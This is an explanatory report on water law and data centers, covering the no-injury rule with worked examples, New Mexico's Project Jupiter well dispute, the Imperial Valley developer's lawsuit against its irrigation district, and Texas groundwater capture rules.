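The main legal test is usually the no-injury rule, which lets an owner change a water right only if the change doesn't harm other right holders. The rule also protects people with later priority dates, since their rights may depend on return flow from upstream farms with older rights.

Suppose a farm has the right to divert 800 acre-feet of water a year and diverts the full amount. Its crops consume 500, and the other 300 return to the river, where someone downstream uses them. If a data center bought the right and consumed all 800, the downstream user would lose those 300. The state therefore limits the data center to consuming 500.

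A data center that returns some water to the river can divert more than 500 acre-feet. If its cooling tower evaporates 80 percent of what it takes in, it can divert 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625 acre-feet, provided the remaining 125 go back to the river.

| Acre-feet a year | Farm | Tower taking 800 | Tower taking 625 | Site returning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 800 | 800 | 625 | 500 |
| Consumed | 500 | 640 | 500 | 500 |
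| Returned | 300 | 160 | 125 | 0 |
| Extra loss to the river | – | 140 | 0 | 0 |

If the data center took the full 800 acre-feet, people downstream would get 140 acre-feet less each year, even though the data center diverted no more than the farm did. If the operator sends the drained water to an evaporation pond, or to a sewer that empties into another river, the site has consumed everything it diverted and can take only 500 acre-feet.

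This farm couldn't quite supply the 100-megawatt site from the earlier examples. That site takes in 710 acre-feet and consumes 80 percent of it, or 568 acre-feet. The farm's 800 acre-feet cover 160 acres at five feet per acre, but the company would have to dry up about 182 acres to supply what the site consumes. The earlier estimate, which compared only withdrawals, was 140 acres.

A transfer that balances over the year can still injure other water users, because a farm irrigates for part of the year and a data center runs all year. Suppose the farm irrigates for seven months, and 100 of its 300 acre-feet of return flow seep back during the other five. The data center consumes its 500 acre-feet evenly over the year, including about 208 in those five months. The river then has about 308 acre-feet less in the off-season than before, because the data center consumes 208 and the farm's 100 no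 longer seep back. The river has about 308 more in the irrigation season, but a city that fills its reservoir in winter still loses water. The state may therefore require the company to store summer water and release it in winter.

In practice, engineers can only estimate the figure of 500 from the crop, the acreage, the weather and records of past diversions, and the buyer's engineers tend to get a higher number than the protesters' engineers. The state often adds conditions, such as meters, monthly limits and a ban on irrigating the old fields with the same right. These estimates and conditions make small transfers expensive, but without them a seller could profit from water that belongs to the neighbors.

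### Project Jupiter and the sod farm

In New Mexico, farm water began going to a data center site in 2025 without a public hearing. The site, Project Jupiter, is a campus for Oracle and OpenAI under construction at Santa Teresa, in the desert near El Paso. WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* puts it at 1,400 acres and 2.5 gigawatts, making it one of the largest data centers in the country.

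The water comes from right LRG-3150E, which belongs to a company named Santa Teresa Capital. The right has a priority date of September 1971 and allows the company to pump 2,400 acre-feet a year. The company has used the water mainly to grow sod. According to meter records that the Center for Biological Diversity compiled, the farm's wells averaged 1,528 acre-feet a year over ten years and never produced more than 2,089 in a year.

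In October 2025, a consultant for the developers told a county planning meeting that they were buying the farm's "excess water" for early construction (Haussamen, 2026, *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters*). By then, three of the farm's wells had failed. On October 21, Santa Teresa Capital asked the state for emergency permission to replace one of them because the two working wells couldn't supply both the sod and a "large-scale industrial project". The State Engineer's office approved the request two days later.

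The office relied on a 1959 statute that lets an owner drill a replacement well and go through notice and a hearing afterwards. The new well has to be within 100 feet of the old one, draw on the same underground source, and take no more water than the right allows. The statute also requires an emergency in which delay would cause "crop loss or other serious economic loss". Santa Teresa Capital published its notice on November 21, four weeks after the approval, and 32 protests followed. When the Center for Biological Diversity went to court in August 2026, the office still hadn't scheduled a hearing.

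The dispute depends mostly on whether selling the sod farm's water to a construction site changes the use of the right. The Center argues that it does, because the farm had always used the water for sod. It also quotes the State Engineer, Elizabeth Anderson, who described the project in a radio interview as taking an existing right "and using it for something else". Santa Teresa Capital counters in a letter to the state that the right already permits irrigation, municipal, industrial, commercial and recreational uses within a large area. On that reading, the use didn't change and only a well moved, by less than 100 feet.

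The Center's reading fits the no-injury rule better. A list of permitted uses doesn't show how much water the farm consumed and how much seeped back into the aquifer, and someone has to work that out before the water goes to a user that may return none of it. But the Center's reading could also unsettle many other water rights. The State Engineer's office warned that a ruling could affect New Mexico State University, a regional water utility, and many towns and farmers, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court*. If every holder of a multipurpose right needed a hearing to switch among the listed uses, a city might need one to supply a factory with water from an old irrigation right.

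The parties also disagree about the emergency. The Center says it wouldn't have challenged a replacement well for the sod alone. It cites a 1959 opinion by the state's attorney general that recommended such a law for farmers whose crops would die before the notice period ended. Meeting a new customer's construction schedule is very different from saving a crop. But the words "other serious economic loss" are broad, and a delay to a $165 billion project would presumably be expensive.

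### The court action and the stay

The Center asked the New Mexico Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to carry out a clear legal duty. On August 23, the court suspended the emergency authorization while it considered the request. The court's *Order* (2026) covered only the use of the new well for building Project Jupiter. It didn't stop construction or suspend the project's other water approvals (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). A separate order the same night paused the hearing on an air-quality permit for the project's power supply.

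The State Engineer's office replied that the 32 protests belonged in an administrative hearing, which it had not yet held. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then sided with the Center against the office. He argued that the office had ignored its own guidelines and failed to act on the protests in time (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG backs environmental groups challenging Project Jupiter*).

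### How much water the campus will need

Estimates of Project Jupiter's long-term water use vary widely. Its agreement with Doña Ana County allows it to use an average of 20,000 gallons of drinking water a day, with a peak of 60,000. In April 2026, the State Engineer's office said the project's two gas-fired power plants would need nearly a million gallons a day, or about 1,100 acre-feet a year. The office said the project's own representatives had provided its estimates. County commissioners who had supported the project were furious. One told Haussamen that they had understood the 20,000 gallons to cover all operations.

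Oracle's figure is much lower. In *Project Jupiter’s Water Use* (2026), Pitcock, a senior vice president at the company, says the cooling and the fuel cells will use less water a year than nine households, averaged over 15 years. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) says the one-time filling of the data center's closed loop will take about 2.5 million gallons (less than 8 acre-feet).

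Meta's data center at Los Lunas, in the center of the state, is a useful comparison because it has been running for years and uses water mainly for cooling. It uses an average of 213.4 acre-feet of water a year, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation by the top lawyer at the State Engineer's office. The table compares this with the figures for Project Jupiter, assuming that a household uses 300 gallons a day.

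| | Acre-feet a year | Multiple of Los Lunas |
|---|---|---|
| Everything LRG-3150E allows | 2,400 | 11.2 |
| Average metered use of that right | 1,528 | 7.2 |
| State Engineer's office, April 2026 | 1,100 | 5.2 |
| Meta at Los Lunas | 213.4 | 1 |
| County agreement, 20,000 gallons a day | 22 | 0.1 |
| Oracle, nine households | 3 | 0.01 |

The low figures cover different water. The county agreement limits drinking water, while Oracle's figure of nine households' use covers well water for cooling and power but excludes kitchens, restrooms and construction. The limit on drinking water therefore doesn't restrict how much the project takes from a farm well.

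A design change probably explains part of the gap between Oracle's figure and the state's. The April estimate was for gas-fired plants. By August, the developers were seeking an air permit for fuel cells, which generate electricity without steam and can need much less water. Oracle's figure may well be right for the new design. But U.S. Representative Melanie Stansbury said in September that the developers hadn't filed any permits with the state for the project's ongoing water use, so nobody had tested the figure in a hearing.

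Stansbury's figure of 782 million gallons a year for the construction phase looks too high, because it equals the full 2,400 acre-feet that the right allows, more than the farm has pumped in any year on record. The Center's petition reports that the new well had produced 103 million gallons (316 acre-feet) since public meter data began in April, and some of that may have gone to the sod. The full right would also be far too little water for the 2,000 to 3,000 acres of green chile that Stansbury said it could irrigate, since each acre would get only about a foot of water in a desert.

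The cooling method matters more than any of these disagreements. The project can rely on a sod farm's water only because it has chosen not to cool by evaporation. If the computers drew the full 2.5 gigawatts and cooling them evaporated one liter per kilowatt-hour, the project would need about 17,750 acre-feet a year, 83 times as much as Los Lunas. At that power, even the state's 1,100 acre-feet comes to about 0.06 liters per kilowatt-hour.

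New Mexico's settlement with Texas over the Rio Grande requires it to cut groundwater pumping in the basin by 18,200 acre-feet a year by 2036, according to *Rep. Stansbury Demands Answers on Project Jupiter's Water Use* (Office of Rep. Melanie Stansbury, 2026). The Center says the state will have to buy and retire farmers' water rights to meet that target. A new use of 1,100 acre-feet would equal 6 percent of the required cut, while the use Oracle gives would be a negligible share.

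Oracle argues that the project is "reallocating existing water usage, not increasing demand", and that the farm's total pumping remains below past levels. This is a good answer about withdrawal, but it doesn't settle how much water is consumed. If the sod consumed the same share of its water as the crops in the earlier example, pumping 1,528 acre-feet would have depleted the aquifer by about 955. Water that trucks spray on a construction site to control dust mostly evaporates, so the same pumping could now deplete the aquifer more than it used to. A hearing on the change would examine this kind of effect.

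### Where the case stands

The stay lasted less than four weeks. On September 17, the Supreme Court rejected the challenges to both the well and the air permit, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). Kinsey reported that the site had regained access to its groundwater in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026). The Center's loss doesn't necessarily mean the State Engineer acted lawfully, because a court can refuse a writ of mandamus if the official's duty isn't clear enough or the challenger has another remedy.

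The Center for Biological Diversity tried again on November 19 in a district court in Santa Fe. *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) says the group wants water use at the construction site paused until the state has met every legal requirement, including a hearing. More than a year after the emergency approval, the courts still have to decide whether the farm's right covers the new use. Even if the Center wins, most of the construction water may already have been used. Hearing objections after pumping starts works badly for temporary uses, which can end before the hearing does.

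### Who gains from a sale and who pays for it

Supporters of water markets point out that the seller agrees to the sale. A farmer close to retirement, or one growing a crop that barely covers its costs, may earn more by selling water than by using it, and the buyer puts the water to a use worth far more money. They also argue that if data centers couldn't buy existing rights, they would push harder for new permits or city water, and no farmer would be paid for either.

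By a rough estimate, a data center could pay several times what a farm earns from the same water. An acre-foot spread on alfalfa might bring in a few hundred dollars' worth of hay. If the 100-megawatt site leased its 710 acre-feet at $1,000 each, it would pay $710,000 a year. That is a little over 1 percent of what it would spend on electricity for the computers alone, which would cost about $61 million at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. The lease would be excellent for the seller, but the price of water alone won't persuade a company to install dry cooling unless the extra equipment and electricity are very cheap.

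The usual reply is that a sale affects people who never signed the contract. When fields go dry, farm workers lose jobs, and the businesses that sell seed, repair tractors and process crops lose customers. Neighbors on the same ditch have to split its upkeep among fewer users. Bare fields can produce dust and weeds. The no-injury rule covers almost none of this because it protects only other people's water. A public welfare test like New Mexico's could cover more, but a mechanic who protested would have to show specific and substantial harm.

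Santa Teresa Capital itself made a version of this argument when it asked for the emergency well. It warned in its letter that losing the region's only commercial sod producer would hurt parks, golf courses, and football and soccer fields in two counties.

Crowley County, Colorado, is the standard example of the harm that selling farm water can do. From the 1970s on, farmers and investors sold most of the county's irrigation water to growing cities. Irrigated land fell from more than 50,000 acres to roughly a tenth of that. Weeds and blowing dust took over many old fields, farm businesses closed, and the tax base shrank. In 2003, the economists Charles Howe and Christopher Goemans compared water markets in different parts of Colorado and concluded that the damage depends heavily on the local economy and on where the water goes. Sales within the prosperous South Platte basin were much easier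 to absorb than sales that took water out of the poorer Arkansas valley, where Crowley County lies.

Many economists would say that a tractor dealer's lost sales are no reason to block a water transfer. A factory owner doesn't need the consent of local businesses to close the factory, and the money from the water creates jobs elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a country or a large state. It's less convincing for a county with one main industry, because the new jobs may be 150 miles away, and a community that has sold its water permanently can't return to farming when crop prices recover.

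The argument for letting markets move farm water is stronger when the buyer is a data center than when it is a distant city. One site might dry up 200 acres, compared with about 45,000 in Crowley County, and it may be in the same county as the farm. Oracle (2026) expects Project Jupiter to create about 4,000 construction jobs and to support 1,500 jobs after that. But few farm workers can move straight into these jobs, and the tax gains depend on the deal local officials negotiate. Doña Ana County gave the project a 30-year property tax exemption in exchange for $360 million in payments, an average of $12 million a year. A region that attracts twenty such campuses, each with evaporative cooling, could also lose farmland on a scale closer to Crowley County's.

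Some earlier transfers compensated the community. When the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California began paying farmers in the Palo Verde Valley to fallow up to about a quarter of their land, it also put $6 million into a fund for the local economy. The land rotates in and out of production, so the valley keeps its water rights. Colorado lets a water court order the buyer to make up a county's lost property tax, but only when a transfer moves more than 1,000 acre-feet of consumptive use a year out of the county. The 100-megawatt site's 568 acre-feet would fall below that threshold.

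Lowering that threshold would cost the buyers little. A 20 percent charge on the $710,000 lease would raise $142,000 a year for the local community. Hay on 182 acres employs very few people, so the charge would probably cover their lost wages. Chile or melons need far more hand labor, and the same charge might fall far short. A state that wants buyers to pay for these losses would therefore do better to base the charge on the crop no longer grown than on the volume of water alone.

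## Irrigation districts and the Imperial Valley lawsuit

Many western farmers can't sell water to a data center because the water right belongs to an irrigation district, a local public body that delivers water to the land within its boundaries. A company that wants the water has to persuade the district's board, which local voters or landowners usually elect. In California's Imperial Valley, a developer is suing the district that turned it down.

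### Who holds the water

Farmers formed irrigation districts because few of them could pay alone for a canal from a distant river. California authorized districts in 1887. A district can borrow money, charge landowners and hold water rights in its own name. It holds legal title to the water in trust, meaning that it must manage the water for the people it serves.

A farmer in an irrigation district orders water roughly as a household does from a utility. Farms in the district usually have no priority dates among themselves, so the board decides how to divide the water in a dry year. Moving water between fields generally needs no state approval, because the district's right covers its whole service area. A neighbor who objects therefore gets no protest hearing like those in Idaho and New Mexico, but can speak at a board meeting, vote against the directors or sue.

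The Imperial Irrigation District is entitled to about 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, more than any other user. The river is the Imperial Valley's only source of water, according to *Achieving an Appellate Victory for Imperial Irrigation District*, an account by the district's law firm, Nossaman. About 97 percent of the district's deliveries go to farms. The district also supplies the valley's electricity, so a data center there needs it for both water and power.

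### What the Abatti case decided

In 2013, the district adopted a permanent plan for dividing its water each year. Cities and other non-farm users came first, and farmers shared the rest, by default equally per acre. Michael Abatti, a local farmer, sued, arguing that farmers owned a right to the amounts they had historically used. The trial judge largely agreed and ordered the district to divide farm water according to past use.

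The California Court of Appeal reversed most of the lower court's ruling in *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District* (2020). It held that farmers have an interest in the district's water rights that is attached to their land, according to Justia's summary of the case. But that interest entitles them to water service, not to a particular quantity of water. The district can change how it divides the water as long as it treats all categories of users equitably.

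Abatti did win one point. The court found that the district abused its discretion because its 2013 plan put almost the whole burden of a shortage on farmers and set few meaningful limits on anyone else, according to the legal research service midpage (2020). The court left the district to choose the remedy. The supreme courts of California and the United States both declined to hear the case. In the commentary *California’s Colorado River Water Users do not have Traditional Water Rights*, Hood, a lawyer at another firm, calls the decision a landmark.

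Under *Abatti*, farmers cannot claim that the water exists only for them, which helps a data center developer. But a company that takes over a farm gets no firmer claim to a quantity of water than the farmer had.

### From wastewater to canal water

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a 330-megawatt data center on 75 acres of county land beside the city of Imperial. At nearly a million square feet, it would be California's largest, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026). Sebastian Rucci, the company's manager and lawyer, filed its case against the district on June 5, 2026.

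The company first planned to cool the site with treated wastewater. Rucci's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* says the company had arrangements with the cities of Imperial and El Centro. It would pay to upgrade their treatment plants, buy the water, and send the 87 percent it didn't need to the Salton Sea, a shrinking salt lake at the northern end of the valley. The city of Imperial pulled out in late November 2025 and sued the county over the project about a week later. El Centro then pulled out too.

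El Centro gave a different account, announcing on December 12 that it had never entered into any agreement with a data center developer. The developer sued the city of Imperial in federal court in January, alleging, among other things, that officials had sabotaged the wastewater plan, according to Aquafornia's *Developer of $10b data center sues city of Imperial in fed court* (2026).

On April 22, 2026, the company asked the district for 880 acre-feet of canal water a year. In exchange, it offered to permanently fallow a 160-acre farm next to the site. KYMA's *Data center developer sues IID for refusing water service in Imperial County* reports that the company leases this land. A tenant can't promise to fallow land permanently without the owner's consent, so the district would presumably want the owner to sign the deal.

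The district's board adopted the Adaptive Water Supply Policy in December 2025 to replace an interim version from 2009. The policy lists data centers among the industrial uses it covers and sets aside up to 25,000 acre-feet a year for new non-farm projects, of which 18,620 remained in October 2025. An applicant pays fees and negotiates a supply agreement, which the board must approve. Before approval, the district considers whether the county or city in charge has adequately studied the project's effects on the environment and the water supply. Rucci says only two industrial projects have obtained water from the district in sixteen years.

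### The refusal under Regulation 21

The district's water manager, Tina Shields, refused the company's application on May 1, nine days after it arrived. TechRadar's *A 330 MW data center wanted to buy a farm* reports that Rucci had described the project as "zero impact" because the fallowed farm would offset its water use. Shields didn't discuss the farm in her letter.

Shields relied on Regulation 21, which covers "small parcel service". It bars new canal connections inside a city, or within 300 feet of a drinking-water supply with enough capacity. The city of Imperial has a large water main within 300 feet of the site. Shields suggested that the city serve the project and, if the city ran short, apply to the district for more water. Her staff had pointed the company's consultant to the regulation in March. She added that the canal gate the company wanted to use had no history of water use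 for those parcels, and that a planned pipeline project would remove the gate.

The district has this rule because its canals carry untreated water. In a 1998 agreement with state health officials, it committed to reducing the number of homes and similar sites that receive this water. State officials have since determined that the district is not a public water system. If they reversed that decision, the district might have to meet drinking-water standards in a canal network built for crops.

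Rucci's main reply is that the company wants raw water for industrial cooling, which the district's rules put in a separate category, "General Industrial Service". Rucci also points out that the city has no duty to serve land outside its limits and is trying to stop the project in court.

He has the better argument about the regulation's wording. Most of Regulation 21 deals with household water and pipes of up to six inches, though it covers some non-domestic uses. A 75-acre industrial site is also hard to call a small parcel. The regulation's purpose fits the building's sinks and toilets much better than its cooling equipment, and sending the developer to a hostile city is close to refusing outright.

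Some of Rucci's supporting points are weaker. He lists three properties in the city that receive canal water even though city mains are nearby. His own exhibits describe at least two of them as farmed, and the regulation restricts only new connections. Rucci also argues that cooling with drinking water would be unreasonable under California law. But the statute he cites applies when suitable recycled water is available, and the company went to the district because it couldn't get any.

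If the company won on Regulation 21, it would probably get a new decision from the district rather than a commitment to supply water. Rucci wants the judge to order that commitment, arguing that the district gave no other lawful reason for refusing. But judges are usually reluctant to make an agency's discretionary decision for it, and the supply policy leaves the board plenty of discretion.

Several pages of the petition also describe hostile statements by board members. The chairwoman, Karin Eugenio, published an article against the project and held a "No Data Center" sign at a public meeting. On May 9, eight days after the refusal, she told voters that nobody had asked the district for water yet. She may not have known about her staff's letter, which would make it harder to argue that her views caused the refusal. Her views would matter more if the application came before the board.

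The district's general counsel declined to comment on the suit (Suzuki, 2026, *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River*). The district will probably base its defenses to the other claims on its policies and on *Abatti*.

### The claim to move farm water without the board

Only the first of the eight counts is about Regulation 21. Most of the others, if successful, would give the company a right to agricultural water, or at least to the same treatment as a farmer.

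The fallowing claim relies on a California statute that treats water saved by fallowing as conserved water and allows its transfer for a new purpose. The district uses this statute to send about 600,000 acre-feet a year to San Diego and other places outside the valley. Rucci argues that the district can't refuse the same treatment to a local company. This is a strong political argument, but the statute protects whoever holds the water right, and in the Imperial Valley that is the district. Selling some of its conserved water doesn't give each tenant the power to redirect water.

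Rucci also relies on a section of the Water Code that lets a landowner assign apportioned water to someone else "for use within the district". The district's rules let a farmer send water directly to another farmer but not to a factory. The Water Code section doesn't specify how the recipient must use the water, which helps the company. But it covers water that a district apportions under the preceding section, which deals with irrigation. The district's distribution plan rests on a different section, which requires the board to distribute water equitably among those willing to pay, so the district can argue that the right to assign doesn't apply to its water. Rucci cites an 1896 U.S. Supreme Court decision about an earlier version of the law and a dissent in a 1957 California case, but says no court has ruled on the exact question.

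In two more claims, Rucci seeks water-sharing arrangements that farmers already have. A farmer can group several fields, even miles apart, into a "farm unit" and use one field's water on another. Rucci wants to group the data center and the adjoining farm in the same way. He also wants access to the district's clearinghouse, where users offer water they don't need that year. The clearinghouse rules seem to allow industrial buyers, but the supply changes every year, so a company could hardly rely on it for a $10 billion campus.

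All these claims rest on *Abatti*'s requirement of equitable treatment. Rucci reads it as entitling industrial users to the same access, terms and fees as farmers. The court didn't go that far. It said the district need not apportion water in any particular manner if the result is equitable. A board could reasonably ask more questions about a new 330-megawatt data center than about a farm.

The last count challenges the fees. Farmers pay $20 an acre-foot and existing industrial users pay $85. Rucci puts the top charge for a new industrial user at $1,109.74 an acre-foot, including a $204.95 fee to reserve the water for up to two years before the project starts. Without the reservation fee, the charge would be $904.79, or about $796,000 a year for 880 acre-feet. Electricity for the computers at full load would cost roughly $200 million a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour, so the water fee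 alone wouldn't stop the project.

The fee could still be unlawful. California's Proposition 218 limits water charges to the cost of serving the property, and the agency must prove it complied. Rucci says the district never did a cost study. The district could answer that its supply is capped, so a new user forces it to pay for conservation elsewhere, and that most of the fee funds this conservation. That argument sounds reasonable, but the district would need figures to support it. A judge might also find the claim premature, since the district refused the application before charging these fees.

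### Does the farm cover the data center's demand?

Rucci says the project would place "no net new demand" on the district's Colorado River supply. According to the application letter, the farm used an estimated 5.5 acre-feet per acre, which comes to exactly the 880 acre-feet that the data center needs. The figures in the petition are lower.

| Acre-feet a year | Application letter | Ten-year average | 2025 apportionment |
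|---|---|---|---|
| Farm's water | 880 | 803.7 | 733.6 |
| Per acre | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Data center's request | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 76.3 | 146.4 |

Rucci proposes to cover the shortfall with water for two pieces of the building site, of 5 and 46 acres. He estimates that the larger piece qualifies for 127.9 acre-feet, based on 2.78 acre-feet per acre. But according to the petition, that land has no historical water use. Its owners have paid a standby charge, which may entitle them to service, but any water delivered there would be new demand. Based on the 2025 figure, the farm's water would cover about 83 percent of the request, and most of the rest would be new demand.

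As an alternative to fallowing, Rucci has arranged to take the water of two other farm fields, which have a total of 561.7 acre-feet in 2026. That is 318 acre-feet less than the data center needs.

Even the size of the request is uncertain. The application equates 750,000 gallons a day with 880 acre-feet a year, but that rate comes to about 840. Suzuki reports 260 million gallons a year, or about 800 acre-feet, which the farm's ten-year average would just cover. The application is also for the full 880 acre-feet during the two years of construction, when there would be few or no computers to cool.

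A bigger uncertainty is whether 880 acre-feet would be enough. If the computers drew 330 megawatts all year, the request would imply a WUE of about 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to the national average but far below the 1.8 figure for AI sites. At 1.8, the data center would need about 4,200 acre-feet, more water than five such farms use. The implied WUE would be somewhat higher if the 330 megawatts include the cooling equipment or if the computers run below full load.

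A figure of 0.38 is feasible if the operator uses dry coolers for most of the year and evaporates water only in hot weather, but summer afternoons in the valley often pass 40°C. The district could remove much of the doubt by writing a firm annual limit into any supply agreement, so that the company would bear the risk of a wrong estimate.

Drainage from Imperial Valley fields flows to the Salton Sea and never returns to the Colorado. The river therefore already loses every acre-foot the district delivers to the farm, so Rucci can fairly count the full delivery and not just what the crops consumed. But the Salton Sea loses the drainage when the field is no longer irrigated.

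If a quarter of the farm's 803.7 acre-feet drains to the Salton Sea, replacing the farm with a data center that evaporates all its water would reduce the lake's inflow by about 200 acre-feet a year. A data center could discharge some salty water into the district's drains, but the district can limit those discharges by contract. The loss is tiny for a lake of that size, but wind already blows dust off the exposed lakebed into nearby towns. The no-injury rule gives the lake's neighbors little protection because they have no water right to this drainage. When the district began selling conserved water to San Diego, the state required it to send replacement water to the lake through 2017. The district's supply policy also lists the lake among the places that a shift from farming to industry could affect.

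So "zero impact" is wrong. The company could fairly claim "little new demand on the river" if it accepted a firm limit and found another 146 acre-feet that someone now uses.

### Why 0.03 percent matters

Rucci calculates that 880 acre-feet is 0.0284 percent of the district's yearly entitlement. It is also a small fraction of what the district sends out of the valley. If this were the only project, the district could supply it without most farmers noticing.

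The lawsuit would affect much more than one project. Water News Network's *Lawsuit Tests Water Strategy Behind California's Lithium Valley* describes it as a test of whether farm water can go to the industries the county hopes to attract around its lithium deposits. The district estimates that new non-farm projects could request up to 50,000 acre-feet a year over the next ten to twenty years, while 21 data centers of this size would use up its reserve. *After months of public outcry, Imperial Valley cities are hitting the brakes* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that more plans for data centers in the valley have already become public.

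Supplying 50,000 acre-feet would take about 10,000 acres out of farming, at five acre-feet an acre. That much water is only 1.6 percent of the district's entitlement, so the valley would remain farm country. If Rucci wins on the right to assign water, the larger change would be that any landowner could send water to a data center, and the board could not refuse on the grounds that the buyer is not a farmer. Nobody would then have to consider farm jobs, the lake or the total number of such deals. A narrow ruling on Regulation 21 would not have these effects.

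### A new user with an old priority

Shortages on the Colorado River make district water especially attractive to a data center. On the lower river, federal law and federal contracts determine who gets water, though they protect uses that began before 1929. A Supreme Court decree recognizes the district's right to about 2.6 million acre-feet a year with a priority date of 1901. As a customer of the district, a data center would benefit from that date rather than hold its own right dated 2026.

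The federal shortage rules of 2007 impose cuts on Arizona and Nevada when Lake Mead, the main reservoir on the lower river, falls below set levels. A 2019 agreement added contributions from California at lower lake levels, but the Imperial district didn't sign it. Both sets of rules run through 2026, and their replacements could require more water from California. The district has already agreed to save up to 700,000 acre-feet between 2024 and 2026 in return for federal money.

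A 2003 settlement capped the district's water supply, and if the district takes too much in one year, it has to make up the excess later, according to midpage. In a year when the district is at its cap, extra water for a data center has to come from another user in the valley.

Fallowing the farm would cover less of the data center's demand in shortage years. If the district cut farm apportionments by 10 percent, the farm's 733.6 acre-feet would fall to about 660. The data center's demand would stay at 880, so the shortfall would grow from 146 acre-feet to 220. After *Abatti*, the board can't make farmers absorb nearly all of a shortage, but a company that can't easily switch off its cooling will ask for a guaranteed supply. Farmers and cities would have to give up water to meet that guarantee. A fairer agreement would cut the data center's water by the same percentage as the farm's and leave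 the company to pay for storage or backup dry cooling.

### The environmental ruling and the county's pause

The district supplies water, but Imperial County decides whether the company may build. The county treated the project's permits as "ministerial", meaning that officials check an application against fixed standards without using their own judgment. Such permits are exempt from the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which otherwise requires a public study of a project's effects. In April 2026, county supervisors approved merging the lots that make up the building site.

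The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club challenged this. In September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt ruled that the county should have reviewed the whole project before approving the merger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review* (Dodd, 2026) reported this outcome on September 1, possibly from a tentative version of the ruling. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reported the ruling on September 9.

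The ruling also weakens the water suit. Rucci asks the court to recognize that the April merger combined the lots into one parcel with combined water service, but that merger's approval is now void. The district now has a much better reason to refuse than Regulation 21, because under its policy it is supposed to consider whether another agency has adequately studied the project. Rucci also repeatedly calls the company's claim to water "ministerial." If a judge agreed, the district would have to provide service without weighing the effects, which is roughly the approach Anderholt rejected for the county's permits.

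Meanwhile, the county's supervisors voted unanimously on June 16 to freeze all new data center projects through July (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). The freeze was still in force in August, when the developer was fighting it in court. A judge struck it down in September because the county hadn't shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The supervisors voted on October 6 to reinstate it, and two of them want a special election on data centers (KPBS, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*).

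The water suit is before a different judge, Jeffrey B. Jones, and was still pending on October 12, according to Bot Mutiny. Even if the company wins, it can't build until the county completes the environmental review and approves the project again.

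## Pumping groundwater in Texas and Arizona

A company that can't get water from a river, a farm or an irrigation district can sometimes drill for it. In much of Texas, it needs little more than the land above an aquifer. Arizona restricts pumping heavily around its big cities but hardly at all in most rural areas.

### Why water under land has its own law

Rivers and aquifers are often connected, so a well near a river can slowly drain it. Nineteenth-century judges had no way to trace water underground. In 1861, Ohio's supreme court called groundwater's movements "so secret, occult and concealed" that legal rules about them would be hopelessly uncertain. Many states therefore left groundwater to landowners while they built permit systems for rivers. Others, including Idaho and New Mexico, apply priority dates to both.

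Under the rule of capture, landowners may pump as much as they like from beneath their land, even if a neighbor's well goes dry. Correlative rights, which California uses, give everyone with land over an aquifer a reasonable share, and in a shortage they all have to cut back. In a managed groundwater area, a public agency limits pumping within a mapped boundary, usually through permits.

### How lawful pumping empties an aquifer

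Suppose an aquifer under 40,000 acres holds 500,000 acre-feet of water. Rain adds 4,000 acre-feet a year, and springs drain 1,000. Farms pump 10,000, of which 2,000 seeps back. A city pumps 2,000 and sends its sewage to a river outside the basin. The 100-megawatt data center from the earlier examples then drills a well and pumps 710 acre-feet a year, none of which returns to the aquifer.

| Acre-feet a year | Without data center | With data center |
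|---|---|---|
| Rain that reaches the aquifer | +4,000 | +4,000 |
| Farm water that seeps back | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| Farm pumping | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| City pumping | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Data center pumping | 0 | −710 |
| Springs | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Change in storage | −7,000 | −7,710 |

At these rates, the aquifer would last 71 years without the data center and 65 with it. Shallow wells would fail much sooner. If drainable water fills 15 percent of the aquifer's volume, the water table would fall 14 inches a year without the data center and a little over 15 with it. A household well with its pump 36 feet below the water table would run dry after 31 years without the data center and 28 with it.

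All of this pumping can be lawful. The rule of capture sets no limit. Even a cap of one acre-foot per acre would allow 40,000 acre-feet a year, which is three times what these users take and ten times the recharge from rain. A court applying correlative rights would have to cut everyone's net use by 72 percent to stop the decline.

The data center causes about 9 percent of the yearly loss, so it makes the shortage worse, but keeping it out wouldn't save the aquifer. The company could offset its 710 acre-feet by paying farmers to stop pumping about 888 acre-feet for irrigation. The farmers' reduction has to be larger because a fifth of the water they pump seeps back into the aquifer.

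### From a railroad's well to a property right

Texas owns the water in its rivers and allocates it by priority date, while groundwater belongs to the landowner, as the law firm Gray Reed explains in *Data Centers and Water Collide in Texas* (2026). Earlier users hold rights to most of the river water, so a new data center has a strong reason to pump groundwater.

The Texas Water Journal article *Texas groundwater rights and immunities* traces the state's groundwater law to *Houston & Texas Central Railroad Co. v. East* (1904). The railroad dug a well 20 feet wide and 66 feet deep in Denison and pumped 25,000 gallons a day for its locomotives and workshops. The household well of a neighbor, W. A. East, dried up. The Texas Supreme Court adopted the English rule of capture and held that the railroad owed East nothing.

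Texas courts have since recognized only a few exceptions. A landowner may not pump maliciously, waste water willfully, or negligently make a neighbor's land sink. In 1999, rural residents asked the court to abandon the rule because a bottling company was pumping about 90,000 gallons a day near their wells. The court refused and left any reform to the legislature.

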